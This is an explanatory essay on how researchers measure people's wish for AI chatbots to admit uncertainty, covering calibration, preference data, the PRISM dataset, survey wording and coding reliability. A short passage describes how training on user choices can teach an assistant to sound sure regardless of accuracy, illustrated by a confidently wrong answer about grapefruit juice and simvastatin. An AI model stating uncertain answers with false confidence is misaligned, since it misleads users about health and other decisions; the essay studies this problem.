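# Measuring whether people want AI systems to admit uncertainty, and how that wish compares with their trust in confident answers

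## What is being measured: wishes, trust, reliance and choices

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to produce likely continuations. Their answers read smoothly whether or not they are true, and users often have no quick way to tell. One proposed remedy is for the system to admit uncertainty by signalling that its answer may be wrong or that it does not know. It might say "I'm not sure", give a low confidence percentage or decline to answer. Many people say they want such admissions, yet in experiments and in records of the answers people pick, they often favour answers that sound more certain. The size of this gap, and whether it is a contradiction, depend on what each study measured.

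Suppose a pollster asks Maria whether an AI system should tell her when it is unsure of a medical answer, and she strongly agrees. A week later she asks a chatbot whether she can drink grapefruit juice with simvastatin, her cholesterol drug, and it shows her two answers side by side. The first reads, "I'm not sure, but grapefruit juice probably raises the level of the drug in your blood, so check with a pharmacist." The second reads, "Grapefruit juice has no effect on simvastatin." The first answer is correct and contains a hedge, which is wording that weakens a claim. The second is confident but wrong, and Maria does not know that. She picks it as the better answer and keeps drinking the juice.

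Her answer to the pollster is a stated preference, which is what a person says they want when asked. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,000 American chatbot users about preferences of this kind. For each of ten topics, from recipe ideas to legal advice, they rated how important it would be to know when the chatbot was not confident. They gave these ratings without seeing any actual chatbot answers.

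Perceived confidence is how sure a reader thinks the system is, based on its wording, tone, detail or labels. It can differ from expressed confidence, which is the confidence the system states or shows. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, distinguish both from the model's internal confidence, which they estimate partly from the probabilities the model assigns to its possible answers. For example, a model might have an internal confidence of 55% in an answer and write "this is probably right", which one reader might take to mean 60% and another 85%.

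Trust is an attitude, the belief that one can depend on the system's answers, and researchers usually measure it with a rating. Warren and colleagues asked "How much would you trust the responses from this AI chatbot?" on a scale from 1 to 5. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) used a longer questionnaire that separates the desire to use a system from beliefs about its ability, benevolence and integrity.

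Reliance is the behaviour of adopting the system's answer or acting on it, as Maria does with the juice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) defines overreliance as accepting incorrect advice and underreliance as rejecting correct advice. In a common experimental set-up, a participant reads the system's answer, then submits their own, and the researchers count how often the two agree. Kim and colleagues note that a participant might have reached the same answer unaided. Agreement is therefore informative only when researchers compare groups, such as people who saw hedges and people who did not.

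Finally, Maria's click is a choice between answers. Analysts infer a revealed preference from many such clicks or from the scores people give to individual answers.

### Why the measures can disagree

Maria's choice can be consistent with her stated preference. Suppose that, in her experience, this chatbot's confident answers are right nine times in ten and its hedged answers six times in ten. She now has two answers that contradict each other, and exactly one is right. If errors in the two are independent, the odds in favour of the confident one are 0.9 × 0.4 to 0.1 × 0.6, or six to one, so choosing it is sensible. It also fits her stated preference, since a hedge is useful to her mainly because it lets her discount doubtful answers. People who want AI systems to admit uncertainty may therefore trust a hedged answer less because they are using the hedge as they intended. Maria's choice is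 wrong here because the system sounded sure when it should not have.

People's trust in a system doesn't always match their reliance on it. Raees and Papangelis observe that people may distrust a system and still have to rely on it, or trust one highly because it agrees with them. Trust ratings can also change when other measures don't. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a study of health information, risk warnings lowered people's trust in the chatbot but not their confidence in their decisions about relying on it.

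*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) draws on the psychology of judgment to suggest three further reasons why people's stated wishes may differ from their ratings. First, a survey item may name a quality, such as "factual", that readers cannot observe directly and have to infer from cues such as length, formatting and refusal language. Two people who both value factual answers may rely on different cues, and an analyst who counts the wrong cue will find no link between what they say they value and what they reward. Second, people have limited insight into what drives their own judgments. Third, some preferences form only when a question calls for them, so people may honestly give different replies when asked about AI systems in general and when asked about two specific answers.

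### The forms an admission can take

Asking an AI to "admit when you are unsure" does not specify how it should express that uncertainty. Kim and colleagues compared a first-person hedge ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") with an impersonal one ("There is uncertainty, but it seems..."). They chose words over numbers partly because people tend to find verbal expressions more intuitive, while even experts misread numerical and graphical ones. According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), the imprecision of words also suits topics for which nobody has a precise probability, whereas a number can imply more precision than the speaker has, since speakers often round.

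Warren and colleagues instead put the signal beneath the answer. Some participants saw a label reading high or low confidence, some saw the same information in a more prominent bubble, and some saw a percentage (85% or 30%). Another version showed source icons with a comment, such as "Not many sources list these same instructions".

All of these attach one signal to a whole answer, although a long answer may be reliable in one sentence and unreliable in the next. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, therefore tested three levels of detail. One group saw a single bar for the entire answer. A second saw the answer broken into a central claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score. A third saw individual words shaded red, darker where the model had assigned the word a lower probability. Readers can easily misread this shading, because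 a word may have a low probability when the fact is certain but can be phrased in several ways.

The most extreme form is the declined answer, in which the system says it does not know and stops. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) treats verbal markers, numeric scores and declined answers as three expressions of the same uncertainty, which earlier work had tended to study separately. They differ for the user, because a hedged answer still offers something to act on and a declined answer does not. A person could therefore want hedged answers but resent declined ones. A survey item that does not specify the form will record both attitudes as agreement.

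People can also interpret the same percentage differently. When Warren and colleagues interviewed eight chatbot users, some thought a percentage meant the probability that the answer was correct, others thought it meant the share of the answer that was accurate, and others thought it meant the share that came from the cited source. One believed that high confidence meant the system had already double-checked the answer.

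### Calibration and the four cells

Calibration is how closely a chatbot's stated confidence matches how often its answers are correct. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers and marks 50 of them "90% sure" and 50 "60% sure". If 45 of the first group and 30 of the second are correct, it is perfectly calibrated. If only 35 of the first group are correct, their accuracy is 70%, and the chatbot is overconfident by 20 points on half its answers. A common summary, the expected calibration error, averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy, weighting each group by its number of answers. In this case it is ½ × 20 + ½ × 0 = 10 points.

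To be useful, a confidence signal needs both good calibration and discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. A chatbot that wrote "75% sure" under all 100 answers and got 75 right would be perfectly calibrated, but its ratings would not help Maria decide which answers to check. Both ideas apply to users as well as to models. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compares a model's own confidence with users' confidence in its answers. In an account from UC Irvine (2025), Mark Steyvers calls the mismatch the "calibration gap" and also refers to a "discrimination gap".

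For worded hedges, the calculation requires converting phrases into probabilities, and readers do this differently. Terranova and colleagues recruited ten people for each of seven languages to mark the lowest and highest confidence that a phrase suggested. In English, the average range was about 23 percentage points wide, and across the data, some annotators' ranges for the same phrase did not overlap.

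Biswas and Lin (2026) also stress in *Signals, Evidence, and Context* that hedging is different from calibration. A system that hedges every answer always admits uncertainty, but it is badly calibrated if most of its answers are right. Maria asked for a warning *when* the system is unsure, which is closer to wanting calibration than to wanting hedges.

Crossing the correctness of an answer with its wording gives four cells.

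| | Confident wording | Hedged wording |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct answer** | Accepting it is right. Rejecting it is underreliance. | Accepting it is right. Rejecting it is underreliance, and the hedge may be the cause. |
| **Wrong answer** | Accepting it is overreliance, and the wording may be the cause. | Rejecting it is right, and the hedge may have helped. Accepting it is overreliance. |

Maria's pair came from the top right and the bottom left, a confident wrong answer and a hedged correct one. Favouring confidence does the most harm with this combination. If the confident answer had been correct and the hedged one wrong, choosing the confident answer would have served her well. When a study reports only that people chose the confident answer, readers can't tell which of these cases occurred.

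Survey respondents only imagine an answer, so their responses provide no observations for any of the cells. People interviewed by Warren and colleagues imagined the mismatches, and mostly found low confidence in a correct answer confusing but acceptable, and high confidence in a wrong one a serious breach. But they knew whether the imagined answer was correct, whereas Maria did not know whether hers was. In the same researchers' experiment, 5,151 participants rated their trust before and after learning whether an answer was correct. The experiment covered all four cells, but each participant saw an example from only one and knew only the answer's wording when giving the first rating.

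Kim and colleagues could observe the same person in several cells. Each participant answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. The system was wrong on half of them, and in the hedging groups half the answers contained a randomly placed hedge. This design isolates the effect of the wording, but the hedges told participants nothing about which answers were wrong. The study therefore cannot show how people would treat a system whose hedges they had learned to believe.

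Choice data usually show which answer hedged but not which was correct, because nobody has checked. Biswas and Lin analysed logs of real conversations, using 489,283 pairs of a chatbot's answer and the user's next message. Such logs record hedges, refusals and visible challenges, but they also leave out whether the answer was right, as well as what the user privately thought and did afterwards.

### How choices become training

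Choices matter beyond research because developers train assistants on them. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides the method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, into three parts. First, people compare answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Developers then fit a reward model, a separate model that scores each answer, so that preferred answers score higher. In a common version, the predicted chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the two scores, so a lead of one point means a 73% chance. Finally, developers adjust the assistant so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes this process as inferring a hidden reward from preferences that are noisy and may differ between people. The process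 doesn't use survey answers about what people want. If enough people click as Maria did, the reward model gives higher scores to answers that sound sure, and the assistant learns to sound sure, even if all of those people would have said in a survey that they wanted it to admit uncertainty.

### PRISM

Few datasets record both what people say they want and how they judge actual answers. The main one is *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), collected between 22 November and 22 December 2023. It covers 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries, recruited through Prolific, a website for paid study participants. The British and American samples roughly match the census on age, ethnicity and gender, but the group as a whole leans white, Western and educated.

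Participants began with a survey. One open question invited them to imagine instructing an AI model how to behave and to describe, in two to five sentences, the traits it should always show. The replies average 40 words, and *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reads them as "top of mind" preferences, which seems right: a trait that someone left out may still matter to them. Participants then rated, on sliders running from 0 to 100, how important it was that a model

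- reflects their values or cultural perspectives,
- is creative and inspiring,
- is well-written and coherent,
- is factual and informative,
- summarises multiple viewpoints,
- is safe,
- learns from the conversation and feels personalised,
- is helpful and relevant.

PRISM also included a box for "Other", but none of the eight items is about admitting uncertainty. The closest item, on factual and informative answers, can't be used to measure this wish, because a person who values facts might welcome a hedge as honest or mark it down as uninformative. Any stated wish in PRISM for AI systems to admit uncertainty therefore has to come from people's own words.

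After the survey, 1,396 participants held conversations with the models, normally six each: two on anything they liked, two about their values and two on a controversial subject. Up to four models answered the opening message. The participant scored each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as 1 to 100 without showing the number, and then continued with the model they had scored highest. Afterwards they rated how well that model's first answer had done on seven of the eight qualities (all except personalisation) and how much each had mattered to their choice. This produced 8,011 conversations and 68,371 scored answers. Kirk and colleagues call the scores "contextual" preferences, because economists use "revealed preference" only with a set of assumptions that justify inferences from choices. Chen and colleagues use "revealed" for the same data.

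Three features limit what PRISM can show about uncertainty. Its 21 models include GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, which are now about three years old and may hedge and refuse differently from current systems. The researchers also told the models to keep answers to 50 words or fewer, so any explanation of what was uncertain left less room for the answer itself. Most of the conversations are about values or controversies, where there may be no correct answer to be unsure of. A model that wrote that it had no personal opinions was declining to take sides, not admitting that it might be wrong. For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 of the participants two years later to judge a newer set of models.

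## Asking people whether they want an AI system to admit uncertainty

PRISM never asked participants directly whether a model should say when it is unsure. A researcher can ask this to learn how common the wish is, but must decide whom to ask, whether to supply the possible answers, whether to describe a situation, and whether saying yes should mean giving something up. These decisions can change the result. In one survey, changing only the topic moved it by 37 percentage points.

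### Whom to ask

Warren and colleagues put the question to 1,000 American adults who already used chatbots, recruited in May 2025 from the volunteer panel of the polling company YouGov. Participants had to use at least one of nine systems, such as ChatGPT or Gemini, at least once a month, and the researchers turned away 1,586 people who used them less often. In this sample, 81% recalled getting inaccurate information from a chatbot in the previous 30 days.

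Their answers can't represent the whole public, though. In a March poll by Quinnipiac University (2026), 27% of Americans volunteered that they had never used AI tools. These people may still get a chatbot's answers through a relative or doctor, and a regulator might want their views. Warren and colleagues also matched their sample to American adults on age, gender, race and education. If chatbot users are younger than other adults, the sample over-represents older users.

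Some clinicians have complained that AI systems don't admit uncertainty. A radiologist interviewed for *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* said, "The software will never say that it doesn't know." Physicians in that study worried that a system that always answers seems certain even when they would keep several possibilities open. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, German trainees in general practice described chatbots that sounded very certain and revealed their limits only when challenged. These few interviews don't show how many other clinicians agree.

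Some of the closest evidence on patients comes from research about doctors. Participants in *To what extent should doctors communicate diagnostic uncertainty with their patients?* found a doctor who expressed more uncertainty slightly more worrying, but some said they would still rather be told. This may not apply to chatbots, because a doctor who is unsure can order a test, whereas a chatbot usually leaves the next step to the user.

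People within any of these groups also differ. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), a study of how AI agents remember their users' preferences, describes a scale that Ratcliff and Wicke used in 2023 to measure how much people like to hear about uncertainty. In their experiment with science news, disclosing uncertainty had no overall effect. But readers who scored high on the scale trusted the scientists more when the story disclosed uncertainty, and low scorers found the story less credible when an outside scientist raised the doubt. A survey of AI users that reports only an average could miss a similar split.

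### Open or closed questions

An open question about AI can show whether people think of uncertainty unprompted. The largest collection of replies to such questions is *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026 by Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. For one week in December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude account to an interview run by a version of Claude, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took part. The interviewer asked what they would have AI do if they could wave a magic wand, and later whether AI could develop in ways that went against their values. Claude then sorted the replies into categories.

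When asked about unwelcome developments, people most often named unreliability (26.7%), ahead of jobs and the economy (22.3%). When Anthropic had Claude analyze the whole interviews, it found that 37% of people talked about unreliable AI getting in the way of good decisions, and 79% of those had seen it happen. Nearly half of all the lawyers interviewed had experienced it first-hand.

Some of the complaints come close to a wish for admitted uncertainty. One researcher described answers that were "internally consistent, confident, and wrong in subtle but compounding ways". An American said that an assistant which sounds sure but is often wrong creates a permanent "fact-check tax". Still, people who worry about errors don't necessarily want hedges. Someone misled by an invented citation may want the chatbot to stop inventing them, and be no happier if it adds a warning. Another 11.7% worried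 that AI is too restricted, and one of them, who called it too timid, might well see hedging as part of the problem. Anthropic's main categories of hopes and worries don't include admissions of uncertainty, so the study provides no count of people who want them. Its participants were also active Claude users, who had found the product useful enough to keep using it.

A closed question makes every respondent consider the same thing, which allows comparisons between groups and over time. But respondents may agree to the same words while meaning different things by them. Warren and colleagues' interviews show how easily this happens. In March 2025 they held hour-long interviews with eight Americans aged 16 to 29 who used AI at least weekly. The participants looked at mock-ups of a conversation about a drug's side effects, in which one reply had a high confidence rating and the next a low one.

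All eight agreed that it would help to know how confident the chatbot was. One said it would show "how much research I should put in myself". Another took a low rating as a sign that the makers were at least trying to be open. But they disagreed about what a figure such as 85% meant, and several switched between meanings during their interview. Someone who takes 85% as the chance of a correct answer should expect about one such answer in seven to be wrong, but someone who thinks high confidence means the system has already checked the answer has little reason to check it again.

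Most of the eight people preferred percentages to labels such as "high" because numbers seemed more exact, but percentages produced the lowest initial trust in the same team's later experiment. Some of the eight found percentages vague because nothing explained how the system had arrived at them. Many asked for sources alongside the rating so they could judge the answer themselves.

Two months later, the survey asked about times when a chatbot "is not confident" but did not define the phrase. Respondents could have ticked "very important" because they wanted a probability or because they wanted to know whether the system had checked its sources. It would have helped to define the phrase or to ask respondents what they thought the chatbot's confidence meant.

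### General questions and specific situations

Warren and colleagues had respondents rate each of the ten topics separately. For health or medical advice, 79% considered it important to know when the chatbot was unsure, as did 77% for legal matters and 72% for financial planning. The share was lower for everyday needs such as recipes and trips (59%), relationship and family advice (58%), and role-play, entertainment or games (42%).

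A general question about whether chatbots should say when they are unsure would produce a single figure, without showing whether respondents had prescriptions or recipes in mind. That figure would suit a general decision, such as whether every chatbot should carry confidence labels. For most other purposes, it is better to ask about a specific use, because people's attitudes to AI answers depend on what is at stake. In the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), many respondents said they verified AI answers in search, especially on health or politics. The security company F-Secure (2026) argues that asking users "do you trust AI?" is not useful, because a person may distrust AI in principle and still accept an answer that sounds convincing.

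Respondents chose from "not at all", "not that", "moderately", "very" and "extremely" important, and the paper's text does not specify which of these ratings count towards the 79%. The result is much weaker if that figure includes "moderately important" than if it includes only the top two ratings.

Nearly all of the same respondents (947 of 1,000) said they checked chatbot answers some of the time, mostly by looking things up online, reviewing the chatbot's sources or seeing what other people had written. But asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was one of the two least common of the seven checks listed.

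Several things could explain why people rate information about a chatbot's confidence as important but seldom ask for it. They may not have thought of asking, or may doubt a chatbot's rating of itself. They may also want a warning without having to request one each time. The importance ratings were also for named topics, while the question about habits covered all chatbot use, including recipes. The low figure suggests that few people seek confidence information, but it can't show whether they would ignore a warning that appeared unasked. A closer comparison would ask people whether, the last time they consulted a chatbot about their health, they asked how sure it was.

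Other recent polls mostly measure related attitudes. Quinnipiac University found that 76% of Americans think they can trust AI-generated information hardly ever or only some of the time. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports an October 2025 survey of 2,519 adults, in which 74.4% agreed that an AI's answer might be wrong even when it is definitive, and 53.3% had seen an AI give a wrong answer that sounded real. People who hold these views might want an AI to admit uncertainty so they can tell good answers from bad, or they might think such admissions are pointless because they already doubt everything it tells them.

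Asking people what they trust is a poor substitute for asking what they prefer. In *Investigating Patient Trust and Intention to Act in AI-Supported Clinical Decisions*, patients expressed the most trust in a doctor working alone but preferred decisions the doctor made with the help of a risk score.

### Why people agree so easily

People can agree with a survey statement without giving anything up. In the survey by Eom and colleagues, 69.5% agreed that using AI in science and technology will have harmful unintended outcomes, and 51.7% agreed that it will have valuable ones. At least 21% must have agreed with both. Those answers are consistent, since a technology can have both kinds of outcome, but they don't show which matters more to the respondents. Similarly, a person can agree that chatbots should admit uncertainty and also that they should give short, direct answers. Agreement with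 both statements doesn't show what that person would want when the two conflict.

Ratings also tend to bunch near the top of the scale, which makes it hard to tell a strong wish from a mild one. In Warren and colleagues' survey, nine of the ten topics scored 58% or more, and three of the five response options expressed at least moderate importance. *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models* (2025) found a related problem when a language model interviewed people about chatbots they had just used. The users' own ratings were much more lenient than the scores a model derived from their interview replies, and the two were only weakly correlated. Part of the gap may exist because the model scored too strictly, rather than because users rated too leniently.

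Wording can make people even more likely to agree. A question about how important it is "to know" when a chatbot is not confident presents the signal as useful knowledge, which few people would turn down. Asking whether the chatbot should "add warnings to answers it is less sure of" describes much the same feature but reminds people of its drawbacks.

Respondents are also likely to imagine a system that works perfectly. One of Warren and colleagues' interviewees liked the idea that a system could recognise whether it was fully accurate. A real chatbot hedges some correct answers and states some wrong ones plainly. Someone who wants the ideal system may find a real one irritating, and their rating of how important it is for a system to admit uncertainty won't show this.

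### Making people choose

According to *AI Versus Accuracy?* (*Columbia Journalism Review*, 2026), people who get their news from chatbots know the answers are imperfect but seem to prefer them to clicking on individual stories. Survey designers can build a similar trade-off into their questions.

The simplest way to find out people's priorities is to limit how many things they can call important. Eom and colleagues gave respondents a list of principles for AI research and development and asked them to select five, so each choice left less room for the others. A survey about chatbots could ask people to rank admitting uncertainty against accuracy, speed, short answers and clear recommendations. A ranking shows the order of people's priorities but not how much more they value one than another, and long lists are tiring to rank.

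Best-worst scaling handles longer lists by showing respondents a few items at a time, in different combinations. A respondent might see "says when it is unsure", "answers quickly", "gives sources" and "keeps answers short", and pick the most and the least important. With four items, those two picks rank five of the six possible pairs. A simple way to score an item is to subtract its "least important" picks from its "most important" picks and divide by the number of times it appeared. An item with 70 "most important" picks and 30 "least important" picks in 200 appearances would score (70 − 30) / 200 = 0.2. This method stops respondents from rating everything highly, but a score only shows how important an item is relative to the others on the list.

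Conjoint designs estimate how much of one quality people would give up for another. In the common version, also called a discrete choice experiment, respondents choose repeatedly between imaginary products that differ in several ways at once, such as chatbots that vary in accuracy, monthly price and whether they flag doubtful answers. The analyst scores each chatbot as a weighted sum of its features and finds the weights that best predict people's choices, often with the same formula that converts a reward model's scores into probabilities.

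If the weights were 0.08 for each percentage point of accuracy, 0.4 for flagging uncertainty and −0.05 for each dollar of monthly price, then flagging would be worth 5 percentage points of accuracy (0.4 / 0.08), or $8 a month (0.4 / 0.05).

Analysts often also report a feature's relative importance, which is the range of its effect divided by the sum of the ranges for all features. This figure depends on the options the designer chose, so it can change even when people's preferences don't. If accuracy runs from 80% to 95% and price from $0 to $20, the ranges are 1.2 for accuracy, 1.0 for price and 0.4 for flagging, so flagging has 15% of the total importance. If accuracy runs only from 88% to 92%, its range shrinks to 0.32 and flagging's share rises to 23%.

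Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies*, review 28 choice experiments and note that one varied diagnostic accuracy from 60% to 100% but diagnosis time only from 0 to 30 minutes, which may have made time look less important. Effectiveness ranked first in 17 of 30 applications, while the format in which the system presented information ranked last in nine. Respondents might treat an admission of uncertainty, such as a confidence label, as a matter of format, or as a matter of effectiveness if the question explains how many errors it helps them catch.

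None of the following studies measured how much people value an AI system's admission that it may be wrong. Under the review's category "decision uncertainty", Zhang and colleagues report that people would pay up to $79 to reduce such uncertainty. That figure comes from comparing an AI that assists in radiation therapy with one that works autonomously, so it concerns human oversight. Another experiment in the category, *Developing mHealth to the Context and Valuation of Injured Patients and Professionals*, asked trauma surgeons about app features such as access to patient data through electronic records. An American conjoint study, *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, asked 3,000 people to weigh data quality, performance, governance and oversight by clinicians.

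Choice experiments have predicted people's choices well in some settings, with more than 93% correct in earlier work cited by Zhang and colleagues. But all the AI studies in the review used hypothetical choices, and none compared them with what people did in practice. *Implementing artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a study of Australian women, describes two more problems. The researchers had to explain the technology before asking about it, which may have changed the preferences they were measuring, and patients are unlikely to face such a choice in real life.

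### Rewriting a weak question

A typical weak item might read:

> AI chatbots should be honest and tell users when they are not sure. Do you agree or disagree?

The word "honest" makes disagreement awkward, no topic is given, and the hedges appear to cost nothing. A stronger version could be:

> You ask chatbots A and B the same 100 questions about your medicines. Each gets 80 right and 20 wrong. Chatbot A states every answer plainly. Chatbot B adds "I'm not sure, please check" to 15 of its wrong answers and 15 of its right ones. Would you rather use A or B, or do you have no preference?

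Accuracy is now the same for both chatbots, so respondents can't choose B just because they think it makes fewer mistakes. They can also see that B's warnings are imperfect. Of its 70 answers without a warning, 65 (93%) are right, compared with 80% of A's answers, but B's users have to check 15 answers that are already right.

The researcher can then vary how many right answers carry the warning. One random group might read that B adds it to 5 right answers, another to 15 and a third to 45. If most people in the first two groups choose B and most in the third choose A, the typical respondent will accept between one and three unnecessary warnings for each error that B flags. Swapping the order of the chatbots for half of each group guards against a tendency to pick the first option. An open follow-up question about what "I'm not sure" means to the respondent would reveal the kind of confusion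 that Warren and colleagues found in their interviews.

The longer item takes more effort to read, some respondents will struggle with the numbers, and respondents learn from it how often each chatbot is right, which real users seldom know. The short item can still be useful if a random half of the sample gets it instead. If 85% agree with the short item but only 50% choose chatbot B, much of the agreement probably depended on leaving out the downside of the warnings.

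## Coding open answers into values

Researchers code answers to an open question by attaching short labels, or codes, to each answer and counting the labels. A codebook lists and defines the codes. If it has no code for wanting AI systems to admit uncertainty, answers that express this wish are counted under broader codes, and nobody can tell from the published totals how many there were.

For *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, published in June 2026, Julia Sepúlveda Coelho and Scott Hale of the Oxford Internet Institute coded all 1,500 participants' replies to PRISM's open question. They found it "quite common" for people to ask AI to admit when it is uncertain, but they give no count.

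### From 1,500 replies to a table of values

In an open question, PRISM asked participants which traits a model should always show, which behaviour they didn't want, and whether the model should act differently in, for instance, professional assistance and storytelling. The question didn't mention uncertainty, so the people who brought it up did so unprompted. Its examples did appear in the replies, however, and many people asked for one manner in "professional" settings and another for "storytelling". If the question had given "admitting mistakes" as an example, more people would probably have written about that too.

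One researcher read every reply and open-coded 400 of them, making up labels as she read instead of taking them from a list. This gave her a sense of the common values, the disagreements and the unusual replies. The researchers then tried having a language model build a codebook by reading the replies in sequence. Its codes were useful at first, but as it read more, they became too broad or repeated each other, and the model rarely corrected them.

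They turned to existing codebooks instead. Scales that measure how human-like a machine seems covered too little of what people had written, so they chose *ValueCompass* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2024). It starts from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values, which sorts 58 values, such as privacy and loyalty, into ten types of motivation. To find what the theory lacked for AI, Shen and colleagues collected 518 research papers, had the model GPT-4o summarise the values in each, and checked the summaries by hand. This added 11 values, including truthful, prudent and interpretability. Shen and colleagues feared that rating 69 values would exhaust people, so they merged similar items, leaving 49.

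Schwartz was describing what motivates people, so some of his values don't suit a chatbot well. None of the 1,500 participants asked for an AI that forgives or has inner harmony. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale adjusted three codes and added two, one for AI that seems human and one for AI that seeks a relationship with the user. They added none for uncertainty. They accept that the codebook misses finer details, such as requests for short answers, because they wanted higher-level instructions. That is reasonable for their purpose, but it makes the results hard to reuse for a narrower question.

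For each value, the coder entered 1 if the respondent wanted it, −1 if they wanted the opposite, 0 if the wish was mixed or unclear, and no number if the reply didn't address it. "Be polite, but don't pretend to be human" would get 1 for politeness and −1 for human likeness. One person coded all the replies, a second independently coded a tenth of them, and a language model coded them all for comparison.

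### Where "admit when it's uncertain" went

Five of the codes look as if they could hold a wish for admitted uncertainty.

| Code | ValueCompass wording: AI should... | Positive mentions | Share of 1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | rely on accurate, verifiable facts | 729 | 49% |
| Interpretability | be easy to understand by humans | 291 | 19% |
| Prudent | analyze information critically and make evidence-based judgments | 276 | 18% |
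| Honest | be truthful in words and actions | 140 | 9% |
| Humble | be humble | 12 | 1% |

Most readers would look under Truthful, Honest or Humble first. The paper even quotes the relevant replies in its discussion of truthfulness, including one that asks the AI not to make up an answer but to "just tell me that you don't know". The coder nevertheless gave requests of this kind two other codes, Interpretability and Prudent. (A reply that also asked for facts would have received Truthful as well, but for that other request.)

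Both choices are defensible. Admitting uncertainty helps people judge how reliable an answer is, and a system that weighs evidence critically ought to notice when the evidence is thin. But both codes also cover many other requests. Interpretability consists mostly of requests for plain or concise language, with some for openness about methods and sources. Prudent includes requests that the AI ask clarifying questions or consider several viewpoints. The count of 291 would include both someone who wrote "use simple words" and someone who wrote "tell me when you're guessing."

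If every request for admitted uncertainty received both codes, at most 276 of the 1,500 people (18.4%) made one, because that is the size of the smaller group. The real share could be far lower. Neither 19% nor 18% measures that share, and adding them together would give a worse estimate.

The ceiling assumes that the coder applied both codes to every request for admitted uncertainty. If she sometimes applied only one, the ceiling rises. It would reach 567 people, or 37.8%, if no reply had both codes and every reply with either code asked for admitted uncertainty. That case is absurd given what else the codes contain, but it shows how much the lower ceiling depends on consistent coding. Anyone with the coded data could tighten the ceiling by counting the replies that have both codes. Even that count would include anyone who wanted simple language and clarifying questions but didn't mention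 uncertainty.

The paper's appendices contain two versions of the instructions for the language model. The version that the researchers identify as the one they used defines Interpretability as being easy to understand, "including having appropriate confidence levels". The other defines it only as being "easy to understand by humans". Both use the ValueCompass definition of Prudent, which doesn't mention confidence.

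The first prompt supports coding the reply "tell me when you're guessing" as Interpretability, but gives no particular basis for adding Prudent, which the human coder added. The second prompt has no obvious category for the reply, so a model following it might well choose Honest. Five extra words in a definition could therefore move the same wish to a different row of the table.

"Appropriate confidence levels" also describes calibration, which is broader than admitting uncertainty. It would cover a person who finds chatbots too timid and writes "be decisive when you know the answer". That person and one who wants to be told when the chatbot is guessing would both receive a 1 for Interpretability, although a developer who acted on only one of these requests might make the other person less happy.

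The second prompt also has contradictory instructions for values that a reply doesn't mention. One instruction is to leave them uncoded, and another is to enter 0. Since 0 also stands for a mixed opinion, a model that entered 0 for unmentioned values would make people who didn't mention uncertainty look as though they had mixed opinions about it.

### How far the coders agreed

Coding involves judgment, so researchers usually have two people code some of the same replies and compare the results. The plain percentage of agreement overstates their reliability when a code is uncommon. For example, if two coders decide whether each of 100 replies asks for prudence, and few do, they will agree on many replies just because both leave the code out. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance.

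| | Coder B: yes | Coder B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Coder A: yes** | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| **Coder A: no** | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| **Total** | 20 | 80 | 100 |

They agree on 84 replies. But if each had picked 20 replies at random, they would be expected to agree on a "yes" for 4 (0.2 × 0.2 = 4%) and on a "no" for 64 (0.8 × 0.8 = 64%), which makes 68. Kappa is the agreement they achieved beyond chance divided by the most they could have achieved:

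κ = (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.16 / 0.32 = 0.5

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale calculated kappa for each code and took a weighted average. The average was 0.49 between the two human coders on the tenth of the replies that both coded. Between the first coder and the language model, it was 0.55 on those replies and 0.51 on the whole dataset. The researchers call this moderate agreement.

In the worked table, where kappa is about 0.5, both coders report that 20% of people asked for prudence, yet they agree on only 12 of the 28 replies that at least one of them marked. Totals can be reliable even when the labels on particular people are not. The real data seem to follow a similar pattern. Nine of the ten most frequent values were the same for the human coder and the model, although the model applied codes more freely and so had higher counts. It is safe to conclude that far more people asked for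 truthfulness than for prudence, but the difference between 291 mentions of Interpretability and 276 of Prudent is too small to be meaningful. An analyst who checks whether the people who asked for prudence also rated prudent answers highly would start with many people in the wrong group, which tends to make a real link look weaker.

The model agreed with the first coder slightly more than the second coder did. But the first coder had seen the model's labels before her full pass through the replies, and they may have influenced her, so the higher agreement doesn't show that the model is the better coder. She noticed this influence only for the code Obedient. The second coder worked without the model's labels, so the figure of 0.49 is less likely to reflect their influence.

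All three figures are averages, so the reliability of Prudent and Interpretability could be higher or lower. The researchers attribute much of the two coders' disagreement to other codes, notably Customisation and the one for helpfulness, friendship and love. They think developing the codebook together and discussing difficult cases would have helped. The first coder says she had never coded open answers before.

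Kappa measures whether coders apply the codebook in the same way, so even perfect agreement would not have shown what share of people want AI systems to admit uncertainty. If both coders always file "tell me when you're guessing" under Prudent, together with requests for clarifying questions, their kappa is 1, but the count of Prudent answers still combines the two requests.

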